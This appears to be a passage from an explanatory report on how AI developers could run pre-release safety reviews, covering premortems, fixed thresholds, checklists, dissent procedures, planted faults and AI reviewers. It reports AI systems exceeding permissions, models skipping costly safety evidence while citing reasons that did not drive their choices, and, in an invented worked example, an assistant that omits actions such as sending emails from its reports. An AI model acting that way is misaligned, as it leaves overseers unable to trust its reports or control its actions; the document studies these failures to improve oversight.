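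As with any held release, nobody can say whether the hold prevented any harm. OpenAI could learn something by continuing to test the model in a sealed environment, particularly if it compared the model's behaviour on long, realistic tasks with the scores that led to the hold. If the breaches were trivial, such as tidying a neighbouring file, the company may have held back a model that was safe enough. If OpenAI fixed the required scores before running the tests, it could also apply the same threshold to the next model.

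### What hindsight does to these stories

Anyone reading about Challenger knows how it ended, and that changes how the evidence looks. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical events. Those who were told the outcome judged it more likely than those who weren't, and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them. Outcomes can sway experts too. Robert Caplan and colleagues reported in 1991 that anaesthetists judged the same care more harshly when the patient's injury was permanent than when it was temporary.

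Boisjoly's soot and the GPT-4o testers' unease therefore seem clearer now than they could have at the time. Suggestions about what a checklist would have caught, including those above, also benefit from hindsight. The item "test for sycophancy" is easy to write in May 2025, so it is fairer to ask whether a reviewer in March would have included it on a list short enough for people to use. The reviewer may well have done so, because OpenAI's staff were already discussing sycophancy. It is less obvious that a reviewer would have included a check for a setting that silently disables a filter and its log, although testing a safeguard on every route is a fairly general precaution.

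Investigators could reduce the effect of hindsight by mixing the original file with files from uneventful releases and giving them all to reviewers who don't know the outcomes. If most of these reviewers also approved the system, the original reviewers probably made a reasonable decision on poor evidence. This would be hard for Challenger, because reviewers would recognize the case, but practical for a routine model update.

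Case reports also leave out warnings that were not followed by a failure. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 planned releases, a reviewer felt uneasy about 30 of the 50 faulty models and 190 of the 950 sound ones. An investigator who studied only the failures would see that the reviewer had felt uneasy about 60% of them, and might conclude that developers should always listen. The 190 false alarms would not appear in any report. OpenAI describes how testers felt about the update it withdrew, but not how they had felt about its other updates to GPT-4o. If they had called most of those slightly off as well, the April warning would have been very weak evidence of a problem. Similarly, shuttle engineers worried about many parts that never caused an accident.

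When a reviewer's concern leads to a fix before launch, there is no accident to investigate and often no record outside the company. Case reports may therefore make expertise look less useful than it is.

Companies also choose what to disclose. Mythos 5 reviewed Anthropic's August Risk Report with access to internal documents and objected to the redaction of an entire incident that it considered among the most informative about alignment, according to The Next Web. Zvi Mowshowitz had been sceptical of such reports, but he credits Anthropic with revealing alarming things that it didn't have to. Two of the six cases here come from Anthropic's own disclosures, but this is only weak evidence that Anthropic makes more mistakes than developers that publish less.

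## How to build a release review from this evidence

Nobody seems to have compared a complete release review of this kind with another way of deciding, but a developer can still build such a review from parts tried elsewhere. In the table, "tested" means researchers in some field compared people who took the step with people who didn't. "Reasoned" means the support comes from argument, an organisation's practice or decisions that went wrong.

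| Step | Main support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Imagine that the release has failed and ask why | Small experiments with students, managers and engineers | Tested for finding risks, not for preventing harm |
| 2. Fix thresholds before results arrive | Reviews that had no cut-off or waived it | Reasoned |
| 3. Confirm known steps with a short checklist | Hospital trials and simulated emergencies | Tested for omissions |
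| 4. Demand proof for each item | Staff who ticked items they hadn't carried out | Reasoned |
| 5. Rate separate questions privately | Job interviews, and the arithmetic of independent errors | Separate ratings tested in hiring, privacy reasoned |
| 6. Discuss the ratings and investigate concerns | Software inspections and doctors' gut feelings | Reasoned |
| 7. Give an overall judgement last | Army interviews and violence assessment | Partly tested |
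| 8. Record the verdict and any dissent | Practice at NASA and other agencies | Reasoned |

### Start by imagining the failure

A premortem is a meeting in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and works out why. Gary Klein devised it more than 30 years ago. Collins, in *The premortem*, describes the usual steps. The leader briefs everyone on the plan and announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person writes every reason they can think of, including ones they would normally be too polite to mention. They read these out one at a time, starting with the project manager. The manager then uses the full list to strengthen the plan. The National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, a training sheet, allows about an hour for the meeting. McDermott (2023), who works at the research organisation MITRE, says a team can do it in under 30 minutes.

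People who see a weakness in a plan often keep quiet because of social pressure or a wish to keep the peace, but in a premortem their task is to find weaknesses. Collins retells Klein's example of a military software project in which a previously silent member pointed out that the algorithms wouldn't run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers already knew of a shortcut that would fix this but had been reluctant to mention it.

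The evidence for premortems is weaker than their popularity suggests. Klein says a 1989 experiment showed that people became 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for an outcome. Collins points out that they only produced about 30% more reasons, and that the researchers didn't assess the quality of the reasons.

Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan* gives better evidence by comparing premortems with ordinary brainstorming. According to Collins, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six, with 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. A panel that didn't know which method each team had used scored the results. The premortem teams named more risks that were both creative and plausible, and were better at naming catastrophic risks that planners had missed in the historical case behind the exercise. This is fairly direct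 evidence that a meeting can help people find unlisted faults, though it comes from a single scenario.

Other experiments measured confidence. Collins describes one with 178 students in which a premortem lowered confidence in a plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) reports a similar drop among 53 students. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were already overconfident, and these experiments didn't establish how good the plans were.

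*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports a side effect from studies of 2,345 people who were predicting sports results or pursuing their own goals. The premortem made them less confident, but they tended to blame the imagined failure on luck and other things outside their control, and they were no more likely to act to improve their results. A release team could similarly blame an imagined disaster on unusually clever attackers. Asking the team for at least one cause that the developer could have prevented might help, though this is untested.

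The premortem should come before the tests, while there is still time to turn a plausible failure into a test.

### Fix thresholds, with a margin

Next, the developer writes down which results will block the release, how many cases each test will include, and who will compare the results with the plan.

Psychologists have a similar practice called preregistration, in which they publish their plan for a study before collecting or analysing the data. In *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues compared 300 preregistrations with the papers that followed, and found that researchers often departed from their plans or failed to report that they had. They also matched 193 of these papers with 193 that had no preregistration, and found no sign that preregistration prevented p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a publishable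 result. A written threshold probably protects a release decision only if somebody without a stake in the launch checks that the reviewers kept to it.

Thresholds also need a safety margin because tests are imprecise. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that AI developers often leave one out, although the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for one.

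Suppose a developer will accept a model that exceeds its permissions in up to 0.5% of tasks, and plans to test 2,000 tasks. If the review allows up to 10 breaches, which is 0.5% of 2,000, a model with a true rate of 0.7% would pass about 18% of the time. If the review allows only 4, that model would pass about 0.2% of the time, but a model with a true rate of only 0.2% would be wrongly held back 37% of the time. Running more tasks reduces both errors.

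### Demand proof for known steps

Teams with a checklist skip fewer known steps, but people also tick items without doing them. Each item should therefore require the reviewer to record something they can learn only by carrying out the step, such as a count, a time or a log entry. The list should be short, and software should take over any item it can enforce.

### Separate ratings, then a verdict

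Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony designed the mediating assessments protocol for large business decisions, such as whether to buy a company. In an interview that the NZ Herald carried, Kahneman said one of its essential purposes was "basically to delay intuition".

*A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, explains how a board would use this method to decide on an acquisition. The team examining the deal chooses a few key questions in advance and writes a chapter on each. Each chapter ends with a rating of how strongly its evidence favours the deal, regardless of how much the topic matters. Board members consider each rating on their own, then as a group. Nobody comments on the deal as a whole until all the ratings are on display, unless a deal-breaker such as accounting fraud turns up.

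The protocol is meant to limit the effect of first impressions on ratings. People form an overall view quickly and then interpret later facts to fit it, so a reviewer who has just seen an impressive demonstration may rate the safeguards too generously. Rating each question separately makes this less likely, particularly if different testers gather the evidence for each one.

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony recommend settling make-or-break questions first. In a release review, one of these should be whether the tests were good enough to find a serious fault.

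The protocol is largely untested. A venture capital firm that adopted it told the protocol's designers that it saved time and had led to several better investments, but the designers admit that measurable effects will take years to assess. The main evidence for the protocol comes from structured job interviews, including the ones Kahneman designed for the Israeli army.

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony advise against giving the ratings fixed weights, partly because executives reject methods that seem mechanical. Executives may therefore prefer to weigh the ratings themselves, but the comparisons of experts with formulas suggest that they often wouldn't do so accurately. One compromise is to display an equal-weight average beside the ratings and require a written reason from anyone who wants to release a system with a poor average. A good average shouldn't override a failed threshold.

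The venture capital firm also rates founders by comparing them with named founders it has met before. Release reviewers could compare a model's safeguards with those of earlier models, which would probably make their ratings more consistent. But the best protected of five dangerous models may still be too dangerous to release, so release thresholds should stay absolute.

Each reviewer should submit ratings, and a probability that the system has a serious fault, before seeing anyone else's. A developer with enough test questions could later weight the reviewers by Cooke's method. During the discussion, any fault that even one reviewer has noted should stay on the list until someone shows it is harmless, because software inspection teams have lost faults in meetings after a member had already found them.

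### Missing evidence, concerns and waivers

Missing evidence should never count as a pass. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes release software that enforces this rule for systems that answer questions from a company's documents. The software can promote a version, block it, send it to a person or mark it as impossible to evaluate. It can't promote a version if a test produces no result or an AI judge returns garbled output. Many simpler tools average whatever results they have, so a system can look better when a test it would have done badly on crashes.

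Zeloni and colleagues also simulated releases in which the new version was worse than the old one. Their statistical gate still promoted between 22% and 35% of these, compared with 29% to 42% for a naive gate. That is a useful improvement, but a developer couldn't rely on such a gate alone.

A reviewer who raises a specific concern should be entitled to a time-limited investigation. The reviewer has to point to something a colleague can examine, such as a transcript, but needn't be able to explain what is wrong with it. If the investigation finds a fault, the reviewers take it into account, and if not, the review continues. If nobody investigates, the release can't go ahead, because the evidence is missing.

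Sometimes a developer will have good reason to waive a failed threshold, for example when an update closes a serious security hole. Each waiver needs a named owner, a written reason and an expiry date. The owner shouldn't be the person responsible for the launch date. NASA's constraint on shuttle launches became ineffective because managers waived it flight after flight. A developer that has waived the same threshold twice should therefore have to fix the problem or openly argue for a different threshold.

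### Do easy holds make reviewers too cautious?

If stopping a release is easy, the most nervous reviewer may end up deciding which models are released. Suppose five reviewers each feel uneasy about 20% of sound models, independently of one another. If any of them could veto a release and did so whenever they felt uneasy, the developer would hold about 67% of its sound models, and people would soon learn to ignore or avoid the review.

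The objection is much weaker if unease leads to a one-day investigation. With 12 sound releases a year, about eight would then go out a day late. Delaying a new feature usually does little harm, but delaying a security fix leaves customers exposed, so each review should state what harm a delay would do.

Developers should also record how often investigations find something. If 50 in a row find nothing, the developer could shorten them or ask for stronger grounds before opening one. Penalising individual reviewers for false alarms would be a mistake, because they could avoid the penalty by keeping quiet. At present, reviewers are probably under more pressure to approve a release than to raise concerns. Drug regulators seem to face similar pressure near a deadline.

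### Who may stop a release

After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators recommended that NASA create an independent engineering authority to control technical requirements and all waivers of them, with no responsibility for schedules or costs. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) describes the arrangement NASA eventually adopted, in which engineers and safety staff have chains of command and funding separate from the project managers'. Under the earlier rules in NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, the authority's rulings on its own requirements bound the project. Project managers could accept a ruling or ask for a review at a higher level.

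Anyone at NASA can file a formal dissent against a decision they think is bad for the agency and important enough for senior managers to review. The two sides first agree on what the dispute is, and each describes the risks as it sees them. A dissenter who still thinks the decision is wrong can appeal up the chain of command, as far as the head of NASA. The agency forbids retribution against dissenters.

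Some details of NASA's earlier process would suit a short review. In urgent cases, the two sides gave a joint oral presentation instead of a joint memo (*Dissenting Opinion Process*). Managers also had to give the dissenter their decision in writing and put it in the project record (*Dissenting Opinion FAQs*).

Hyde and colleagues warn about "churn", in which people keep disputing a decision without filing a dissent, or delay work by threatening to file one. A developer could avoid much of this by giving reviewers a few hours after the verdict to accept it or dissent in writing.

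Formal dissent is less suitable for a vague worry. NASA expects dissenters to support their argument with data, which Roger Boisjoly could not fully do the evening before the Challenger launch. The process also normally begins after somebody has made a decision. Reviewers therefore need an earlier and easier way to get a concern investigated.

It is hard to tell how often dissent procedures change decisions. *Stifling Dissent*, a report by the US watchdog group POGO, found few public cases in which they had. But successful dissents may leave little public record, and the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, expects informal discussion to settle most disagreements. The report also distinguishes channels that only pass a dissent on to leaders from those that investigate it and reach a conclusion. A release review needs the second kind, because a manager can read a reported objection and do nothing.

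An AI developer could reasonably let any reviewer start an investigation and let a safety lead who isn't responsible for the launch date hold the release. Only a named senior manager could overturn the hold, and they would have to give written reasons.

### Planting faults to give reviewers feedback

Release reviewers rarely learn whether their judgements were right. Airport screeners have the same problem, because they may work for years without seeing a real bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that inserts a false image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Screeners press a button to report a weapon, and the software then shows them whether they caught or missed a false image.

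This gives screeners practice, feedback and a measured detection rate. It may also keep them alert. In laboratory experiments published in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare.

A developer could slip altered transcripts into the ones testers read, such as one in which a model deletes a file without permission. At two a week, a tester would see about 100 in a year. If the tester caught 70, the tester's true detection rate would probably lie between 60% and 78%. Real faulty releases could take decades to provide as much information.

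Testers should know that planted faults exist but not when to expect them. They should report every fault in the same way and find out straight away whether it was planted, so that nobody dismisses a real fault as an exercise. The developer needs to count false alarms, or a tester could get a perfect score by reporting everything. Planted transcripts have to look natural so that testers don't learn to spot the editing.

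Planting faults in release reviews is a reasoned step, and even a high score on the planted faults doesn't show that a tester would notice a new kind of fault.

### AI systems as reviewers

Anthropic already uses models to search transcripts and comment on its risk reports. Models are useful as first readers because they can read every transcript, while people can read only a sample, but this doesn't show how far reviewers should rely on them.

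Zeloni and colleagues tested whether two AI judges could identify answers that the source documents didn't support, using 1,200 answers for each judge. Given one supported and one unsupported answer, the cheaper judge, gpt-4.1-nano, scored the supported one higher about 60% of the time and gpt-4o about 78%, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure for gpt-4o ranged from 62% to 88% across datasets. Both models are now old, so current ones may do much better. All of gpt-4.1-nano's output was perfectly formatted, so checking the format wouldn't have revealed how unreliable its scores were.

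Zeloni and colleagues check a judge against human labels in each new setting, using at least 100 cases for serious use, and repeat the check whenever the model changes. Release reviewers could use planted transcripts for the same purpose.

An AI reviewer also has to look at the evidence. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, September 2026) put four models in charge of invented deployment decisions in fields such as healthcare and cybersecurity. Each model could inspect safety evidence first or deploy without it. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing.

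| Model | Inspected the evidence, all cases | Inspected when it was free | Inspected when it cost 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 100% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 100% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 100% | 33% |
| o3 | 48% | 100% | 18% |

The last two columns come from a separate set of 50 scenarios. Tafveez chose some of these because models had often skipped the evidence in them, so the percentages don't indicate how often models would skip evidence in general, but they do show that cost strongly affects how often models skip it.

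The severity of the possible problem also affected how often the models inspected the evidence. When severity was negligible, o3 inspected it 15% of the time, and when severity was high, 89%. The probability of a problem had much less effect. Raising it from 10% to 70% increased inspection by at most 21 percentage points.

The points make it possible to work out how much the probability should have mattered. Assume that inspection always reveals a problem, and that every problem causes a failure if the model deploys anyway. With a probability p of a problem, skipping the evidence earns 100(1 − p) − 150p points on average. Inspecting at a cost of c earns 100(1 − p) − c. Inspecting is therefore worth it when

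c < 150p

At 10%, inspection is worth up to 15 points, and at 70% it is worth up to 105. Across the ordinary costs Tafveez used (0, 10, 30 and 60 points), a model that maximised its score would inspect in half the cases at 10% and in all at 70%. The models' behaviour changed much less, even though most of their explanations referred to expected value. An AI reviewer's stated reasons may therefore be a poor record of what influenced its verdict.

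Once the models had seen evidence that required a halt, they did much better, choosing correctly in 88% to 100% of cases. These were written scenarios with artificial points, and models may behave differently in a real review. Still, an easy precaution is to show an AI reviewer all the safety evidence automatically.

It also seems sensible to let an AI reviewer raise a concern and start an investigation, but not to count its approval as a vote. A model that reviews its own successor may share the successor's blind spots, so its approval could add very little.

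### A worked 72-hour review

In this invented example, a developer wants to update an AI assistant that reads and sends customers' email. The current version can stay in service, so delay would do little harm. Managers judge that a serious fault would do 20 times as much harm as the delay, so they should hold the update if the chance of a serious fault is above 5%. A week earlier, they had also set a limit of 4 permission breaches in 2,000 tasks.

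The review opens with a 30-minute premortem. One engineer imagines that the update misbehaved and nobody could restore the old version quickly. The team adds this failure to the checklist as the ninth item.

| Item | Proof required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The release file is the one that testers used | Digital fingerprints of both files | Match |
| 2. All planned tests have finished | Number finished and number planned | 31 of 31 |
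| 3. The model stays within its permissions | Breaches in 2,000 tasks (limit 4) | 3 |
| 4. Refusals have not weakened | Harmful requests answered by old and new versions | 2 and 2 |
| 5. The filter works on every route to the model | A blocked test request and a log entry from each | **Fail:** 5 of 6 |
| 6. Alerts reach someone on duty | Time taken to reply to a test alert | 4 minutes |
| 7. The outside tester has finished | Report naming the version tested | Received |
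| 8. Monitoring records the model's actions | Actions recorded in a test task | 14 of 14 |
| 9. Staff can restore the old version | Time taken in a rehearsal | 11 minutes |

The item fails on the route for overnight jobs, where the filter blocked the request but left no log entry. Without a log, nobody could tell later whether the filter was still working, though a hurried reviewer might pass the item because the filter worked in the test. An engineer corrects a setting by hour 9 and repeats the test on all six routes.

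By hour 30, five reviewers have privately rated the evidence on four questions from 1 (strongly against release) to 5 (strongly for it) and estimated the chance of a serious fault.

| Reviewer | Quality of testing | Dangerous capability | Safeguards | Everyday behaviour | Chance of a serious fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2% |
| B | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3% |
| C | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 12% |
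| D | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1% |
| E | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4% |

The average estimate is 4.4%, so a rule based only on the average would release the update. In the discussion, C says six transcripts of long tasks seem wrong but can't explain why. Because C can name the transcripts, the concern is specific enough for a 24-hour investigation, which begins at hour 32.

A colleague who hasn't heard the concern reads the six transcripts mixed with six from the current version. She notices that the new version's closing reports sometimes leave out things it did. Testers then run 400 long tasks on each version and use software to compare the log of actions with the report. The current version leaves out at least one action in 8 tasks (2%), and the new version in 34 (8.5%). A gap that large would very rarely occur by chance. Most of the missing actions are trivial, but in six tasks the new version sends an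 email without mentioning it, which the current version never does.

This was an unlisted fault. The 31 planned tests checked what the model did, but none checked whether it reported its actions accurately.

At hour 58 the reviewers privately write down their verdicts. Four want to restrict the update to customers who approve each email before the assistant sends it, while engineers fix the reports. E wants to hold the update, because the assistant can also delete messages and customers might not find out. The safety lead chooses the restriction, and E dissents in writing. At hour 66 the head of research hears E and the safety lead together. She keeps the restriction but also requires customers' approval for deletions.

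The developer releases the restricted update at hour 70. The record contains the ratings, the test results, E's dissent and the head of research's reasons. Staff will withdraw the update if it sends or deletes any message without approval, and this condition is also in the record. The next review's checklist will include a test for unreported actions, with a threshold fixed in advance.

C's concern could easily have been a false alarm. Assuming such investigations find half of all serious faults, finding nothing would have lowered the average estimate from 4.4% to about 2.3%. The developer would then have released the update to everyone, about a day late. C's estimate would have fallen only from 12% to about 6%, still above the threshold, so C might reasonably have dissented.
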